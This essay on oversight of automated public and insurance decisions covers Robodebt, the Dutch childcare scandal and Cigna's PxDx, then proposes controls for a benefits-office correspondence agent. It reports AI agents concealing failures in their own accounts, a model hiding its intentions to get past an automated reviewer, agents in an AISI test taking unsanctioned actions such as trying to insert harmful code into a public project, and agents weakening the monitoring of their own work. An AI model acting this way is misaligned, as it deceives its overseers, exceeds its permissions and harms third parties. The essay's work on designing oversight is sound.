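
Inquiries and reporters have documented three failures in enough detail to show what these tests would have found. Only the Dutch system used machine learning, so an audit programme limited to AI would have missed the other two.

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with yearly figures from the tax office. Where it had no better data, it spread the year's pay evenly across all 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no pay, would average A$500 a fortnight and seem to have hidden income the whole time she was on benefits. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains that a yearly average can't prove a debt for a particular fortnight, but the scheme left it to recipients to prove that they owed nothing.

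The software applied fixed rules, and the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Removing staff made the process fast, and Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the department could raise as many cases in a week as it used to raise in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding of "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the scheme's online phase.

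The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's summary of the inquiry, reports that the government demanded about A$1.7 billion from some 453,000 people and sent 20,000 notices a week at the peak. After refunds and other costs, the scheme lost A$565 million. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the commission, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

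The Australian government defended the Robodebt scheme for years. It stopped raising debts from income averaging alone in November 2019, and in 2020 it cancelled the debts, apologised and settled a class action, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). BTW Media reports that the settlement was A$112 million on top of the refunds. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions, and the government promised to consider it (iTnews).

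NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says the national anti-corruption commission concluded in March 2026 that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*, the commission didn't refer either of them for prosecution because it had too little admissible evidence. One of the two, a deputy secretary, had misled the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of the scheme. An auditor who relies on interviews with senior officials can be misled in the same way, which is a good reason to plant test cases and trace decisions directly.

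An auditor could have seen from the appointments alone that nobody was reviewing the online debts. A caseworker with the time and power to get payslips from employers would have stopped many false debts. But a caseworker who had to follow the averaging rule would have approved them, and an auditor who treated that rule as correct would have marked all her decisions correct. Tribunal members rejected income averaging in many individual appeals, but the department kept using it. The rule was at fault, and so was a savings plan that depended on sending more notices than staff could check.

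### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past childcare allowance applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. The model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that an official manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications but got no information about why the model had scored them so highly.

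An official in that position can check whether the papers are complete, but she cannot tell that the model picked the family partly because of a passport. She may also assume that any application that reaches her desk has something wrong with it. An auditor watching a few reviews could have exposed the problem quickly by asking each official why she had the file.

The model was only one source of the harm. Fraud teams also targeted whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to all of their customers. When officials found a mistake, even a missing signature or an unpaid share of the fees, they often demanded the entire year's allowance back. Families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes, and many lived with the debt for years. Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the authorities have since recognised well over 30,000.

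The Dutch tax authority resisted parents' complaints for years and withheld documents from some of them. Until October 2019, the highest Dutch administrative court interpreted the law to mean that a small mistake could cost a family the whole allowance. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the report of a parliamentary inquiry published in December 2020, criticised parliament and the courts as well as officials. The government resigned the next month. It promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, though many waited years for a full settlement. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

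Telling officials why the model had flagged a family would have helped, because some of them might have objected to the use of nationality. But it wouldn't have saved a parent who really had forgotten a signature. Even the most careful reviewer would have found that mistake and demanded the full amount back, because that was how officials and courts read the rules at the time. The data and the rule both needed changing, and the reviewers couldn't change either.

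### Cigna's PxDx

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check whether it covers the test or treatment on a claim for the diagnosis given. If it doesn't, a Cigna doctor can sign the denial. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that he and his colleagues signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

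These doctors would probably have passed the first test, because they had medical licences and the authority to approve a claim. The comparison of times reveals the problem. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Even two minutes per claim, a short time for reading a medical file, would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months.

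The harm was mostly financial, since PxDx checked claims after treatment. Patients received bills they had expected their insurer to pay, and ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PxDx is simple sorting software that doesn't use AI and helps it pay doctors faster. When patients sued in July 2023, the company called the case "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services go through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*).

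The patients allege that Cigna rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law requires. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge accepted that three of them had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. In March 2025 he let part of the case continue, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and trial was set for 30 November 2027, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). A similar class action is under way in Connecticut, and neither court has decided whether the reviews were lawful.

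Of the three cases, better review could have helped most in this one. A doctor who opened the file might have found a good reason for the test that the billing code didn't show, and she had the power to approve the claim. Cigna could reply that comparing two codes needs no medical judgement, and that may be right for a test that no doctor would defend. But then the doctor's signature only makes the denial look like a medical decision. A full review may also cost more than a cheap blood test, so for small claims the insurer could ask the patient's doctor for the missing diagnosis, or just pay.

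## Overseeing AI agents that take many actions

The claims tool makes one recommendation per claim, so the caseworker has one thing to check. An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task through a series of actions, with limited supervision. Suppose the benefits office also adopts an agent to handle its correspondence. When a claimant writes to ask why her payment is late, the agent opens her file, looks up the payment, drafts a reply, sends it and updates the record. The office receives 6,000 letters and emails a month, and the agent takes about 25 actions on each, for a total of about 150,000 actions a month.

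### Why approving every action breaks down

Having someone approve each action in advance is the obvious way to keep a human in the loop, but at ten seconds per approval it would take about 417 hours a month, more than the office's five caseworkers have for reviewing claims. Ten seconds is also too short to read the letter that prompted the action. If the agent worked only during office hours, it would take about 14 actions a minute, so a single approver would have to decide on each in about four seconds or make the agent wait.

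A long task also has more chances to go wrong. If each action has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one error in *n* actions is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With an error rate of 0.5% per action, about 12% of letters would involve at least one wrong action. In practice the errors are related, because each step builds on earlier ones. If the agent opens the wrong person's file at the second step, it can do everything else properly and still send a stranger's details to the claimant. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the EU's data protection supervisor has raised the problem of errors cascading through several decisions before anyone spots them.

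Steps that look harmless one by one can cause harm in combination. Suppose a claimant's former husband writes to ask about an old joint claim. The agent opens the file, drafts a reply that includes the claimant's current address, and sends it. Each step is routine, so someone who approved them one at a time, in between actions on other letters, might not notice that the reply would disclose the claimant's new address to her former husband.

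The approver may also see only the agent's own account of its actions. If the agent has mistaken the former husband for the claimant, its request might read "Reply to claimant about her joint claim". Reading that sentence carefully won't reveal the mistake. An approver also never gets a request for something the agent has failed to do. If the agent files an appeal as a general complaint, the claimant may miss her deadline even though no one approved anything that looked important.

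### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's argument

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the way companies currently design agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The person using an agent usually has to supervise it too. Each permission request interrupts her own work, so she has a reason to approve it quickly. After enough requests, she stops paying close attention, which is known as *approval fatigue*.

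To judge an agent's request properly, a human reviewer must remember the agent's plan, know what it has done so far and foresee what the next action could lead to. This information is scattered through long logs that grow faster than she can read them. Mitchell and colleagues complain that developers mostly judge agents by speed and completed tasks, and treat oversight as a separate matter. They also cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. A human in the loop is therefore a meaningful safeguard only if she "can independently see into the loop".

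The paper connects this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves her less prepared for the rare cases when she is most needed. The paper makes an argument and does not report an experiment, and the evidence on long-term loss of skill is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. Its claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" seems more plausible over a long afternoon of approvals than over a whole career.

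The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired people approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training can favour confident summaries over correct actions, making the summaries even easier to approve. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that this has happened in any particular product. But the risk is a good reason for the benefits office not to let the provider count approvals by the office's staff as proof that the agent works.

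Many of their remedies resemble measures the office already uses for caseworkers, such as recording a judgement first, taking breaks, practising without the tool and checking for planted errors. Others are more specific to agents:

- **Review related actions together.** The agent completes a logical unit of work, and a person then sees all the proposed changes at once. In the former husband's case, the approver would see the address and the recipient side by side.
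- **Leave routine checks to software.** A program can confirm that a letter's claim number matches the file, which saves the person's attention for questions that need judgement.
- **Watch how people approve.** An approver who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise has probably stopped reviewing. The agent's style matters too, since its summaries might become more confident or easier to skim as people tire.
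- **Separate the roles.** The person who approves an action shouldn't be someone who benefits from its approval.

Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance. They prefer combining several measures, partly because some, such as breaks and planted errors, still work when the approver's judgement is failing.

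One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while its plan is still unfolding. Usage data suggests that people do adapt, but partly by approving fewer of the agents' actions.

### How people handle permission requests

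The best data comes from companies that sell coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to take an individual action. Anthropic had reported 93% a few months earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A quarter of interactive sessions now start with the permission checks switched off.

Like a low override rate, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the requests probably concern safe commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which is more revealing. People may read a plan more carefully because it describes the work in terms they care about. They may also have more opinions about how to do a job than about whether to run one command. In either case, it seems better to ask for human judgement on plans than on individual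 commands, although an agent may not stick to the approved plan.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between an instruction and the next stop), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring and stepping in (being "on the loop").

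That interpretation is plausible but a little generous. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). People who interrupt to get better code aren't necessarily watching for harm. Among Anthropic's business customers, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where a mistake is presumably harder to spot. These last two figures are estimates by Claude, which tended to report human involvement where there was none.

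*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes how users frustrated with approvals create new risks. Some give the agent full access, and others write a rule that allows a whole class of commands, which can let through almost anything. OpenAI's alternative is to have a second AI agent review the requests. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, manual approval would have interrupted a person for 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of those actions and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

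So a person had to deal with 3 requests instead of 720. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were right.

### Whether constant approval makes agents safer

Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action will create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Gomes and McPeak, developers of the coding tool Cursor, say that asking for approval too often creates a safety problem because people stop reading the requests.

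Anthropic tested whether people would block a dangerous command by having 1,053 paid professionals work on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Participants blocked it only 13.6% of the time, while the company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

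| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The benefits office would be spending hundreds of hours for a very small improvement.

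This is strong evidence against approving everything, but there are reasons for caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. The automated check also did worse in an earlier, much smaller Anthropic test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

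Human approval may still be useful when people use it sparingly. In the study, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that fewer requests would help. But 17% is still very low, so fewer requests won't be enough unless the approver also gets better information and has time to read it. Anthropic itself still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

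Agents' mistakes are also unusually easy to catch and undo in software, because a programmer can often test the code and go back to an earlier version. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of its business customers' agent actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly every task of a correspondence agent ends with sending such a message. The office therefore can't directly copy the habits of software companies, but making claimants wait for someone to approve a simple acknowledgement wouldn't protect them.

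Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which their automated reviewer could be misled, and they warn that it doesn't guarantee security. A model hiding its intentions might make a request that looks harmless, or do damage through actions that don't require a request.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence both for and against relying on people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring several models' cyber abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. The project's maintainer refused it, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

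A human reviewer, the maintainer, therefore stopped the worst outcome. The maintainer was in a much better position than someone approving an agent's every step, because he or she had one proposed change to judge, could inspect it directly and had full power to refuse it. The maintainer also didn't work for AISI and had no stake in the agent finishing its task.

But AISI also warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. A different or busier maintainer might have accepted the change. AISI's staff hadn't been watching the runs live. The unsanctioned behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July. Staff discovered it on 28 July through general security monitoring and ended all the runs within about an hour.

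AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an agent in ordinary use would behave this way. OpenAI has also reported cases in which its agents weakened the monitoring of their own work. Both reports are reasons for an office that buys an agent to put the important limits and records where the agent can't change them.

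### An owner and a short list of rights

The benefits office's procedure starts with a named owner for the correspondence agent. This should be the head of customer service. Neither the provider nor the agent can take over this responsibility. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that when the ICO asked for evidence on agents in October 2026, its director of technology regulation said their autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had already said that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It plans to use the evidence for guidance and a statutory code of practice, so British institutions should expect more detailed rules.

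In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly argues that a provider's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility for what a model does on its behalf. He wants companies to treat models as they would a powerful employee, who might make mistakes or be compromised without being malicious.

The agent therefore needs its own login, so that nobody reading the records mistakes its work for a caseworker's. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, points out that companies don't let an analyst sign for the treasury account just because she is brilliant. They keep a register of who may do what, and he suggests adding agents to it. The office's entry for the agent would name its owner, list its permissions and give the date they expire unless the owner renews them. If the provider releases a model that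 can decide claims, the office still doesn't have to let it do so. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of its abilities.

Limiting which files the agent can open is only part of this. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish the right to see data from the rights to draw inferences from it, use tools and take actions. The correspondence agent may need to see a claimant's bank details to explain where a payment went, but it doesn't need to be able to change them. It also shouldn't infer from a friendly remark about "my partner" that the claimant is hiding a second income.

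### Sorting the agent's actions

Before launch, the owner sorts the agent's possible actions into three groups, mainly by how harmful and how reversible a mistake would be.

| Allowed without approval | Needs a person's approval | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Open the file that matches the sender's verified identity | Reply to anyone other than the claimant, such as a landlord or former partner | Open files unrelated to the letter |
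| Draft any reply | Send a reply about how much someone will get, or a deadline for appealing | Decide a claim, or start, stop or change a payment |
| Send a standard acknowledgement to the address on file | Send medical or other sensitive information | Change bank details |
| Ask for a missing document, using approved wording | Change a postal address | Delete letters or records |
| Add a letter to the claimant's file | Close a letter that might be an appeal | Change its own rights, instructions or monitoring |
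| Pass a letter to a caseworker | Send the same message to more than 20 people | Use another person's login |

Anything not on the list needs approval until the owner has considered it. The forbidden actions need technical controls as well as written instructions. AISI hadn't specifically told its agents to avoid some of the things they did, and it concluded that containment shouldn't rely on a model to stay within its boundaries. Nadella also wants controls on access and actions to be outside the model. The office's payment system should therefore reject any payment change attempted from the agent's login, regardless of the agent's instructions.

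Suppose these rules send 600 replies a month to a person for approval, only 0.4% of the agent's actions. At six minutes each, the approvals take 60 hours. Staff spend another 20 hours checking a random 200 of the other 5,400 letters, including ones the agent only filed. If the agent makes a serious mistake on 2% of those 5,400, the sample should include about four of the mistakes a month. The total of 80 hours is roughly half a full-time job, and the office should plan for that before it counts the savings from the agent.

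### What the approver sees

Each request covers a whole reply and every change that goes with it. The screen shows the claimant's original letter, the draft, the recipient's name and address, and the relevant facts, drawn directly from the office's database. In the former husband's case, the approver would see that the recipient's name doesn't match the claimant's and that the draft contains her address.

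The approver sees the agent's explanation only after looking at everything else. Anthropic applies a stricter rule to its automated check, which receives the user's instructions and the agent's actions but not the agent's commentary. The company wanted to prevent that commentary from causing a bad decision, and the check performed worse on one test when it received both the commentary and the results of earlier actions. Human approvers need more context than the software does, but a confident explanation can persuade them too.

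The approver can send the reply, correct it, refuse it or take over the correspondence. She shouldn't have a target for the number of letters answered or be working through her own letters at the same time. The office should also check its software's settings, because Anthropic announced in October that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. An office might otherwise believe a person approves certain actions when nobody does.

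### Monitoring, logs and the stop

Software checks the other actions as they happen. It applies simple rules, such as blocking a reply if the claim number and the recipient don't match. A second AI system can look for problems that are harder to define, such as a letter that threatens a penalty the office never imposed. Nadella accepts that models can check one another but warns against ending up with one opaque model checking another. The office should therefore keep the simple rules even if the AI reviewer seems to make them unnecessary.

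The monitoring needs a clear point at which a person takes over. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session. The benefits office could suspend work on a letter after three blocked actions and alert a duty officer, who would have to look at it within 15 minutes. If this happened with three letters in a day, the officer would stop the agent altogether. As with the claims tool, the officer needs a deputy.

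For each letter, the log records what arrived, which files the agent opened, what it drafted, which checks it passed, who approved the reply and what the office sent. It also records any handover of work from one agent to another. Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* reports that Nadella also calls for tamper-proof logs and independent audits. The benefits office therefore gives the agent a login that can't edit or delete the records.

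Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent at any moment. Microsoft holds that an authorised person should always have this power, even in the middle of a task. Constantin reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026) that this is one of seven rules Nadella proposed for companies. The duty officer should be able to stop the agent without the owner's permission. The office can cancel the agent's login and freeze the outgoing mail, so she shouldn't have to ask the agent to stop.

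Staff need to be able to stop an agent quickly. OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop the run that Pistillo and colleagues described. In that time, the correspondence agent would take about 2,100 more actions and deal with about 85 letters. The office can give staff more time to step in by holding every email for 30 minutes before sending it, which delays claimants very little and requires no approvals.

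Every three months, the office should test that it can stop the agent while the agent is working on real letters. The test should include letters that the agent has half finished. If the agent is stopped after telling a claimant that her documents arrived but before adding them to her file, a caseworker might later refuse her claim because they are missing. Staff therefore need a list of every interrupted letter and the steps the agent took on it, so that they can finish them by hand the same day.
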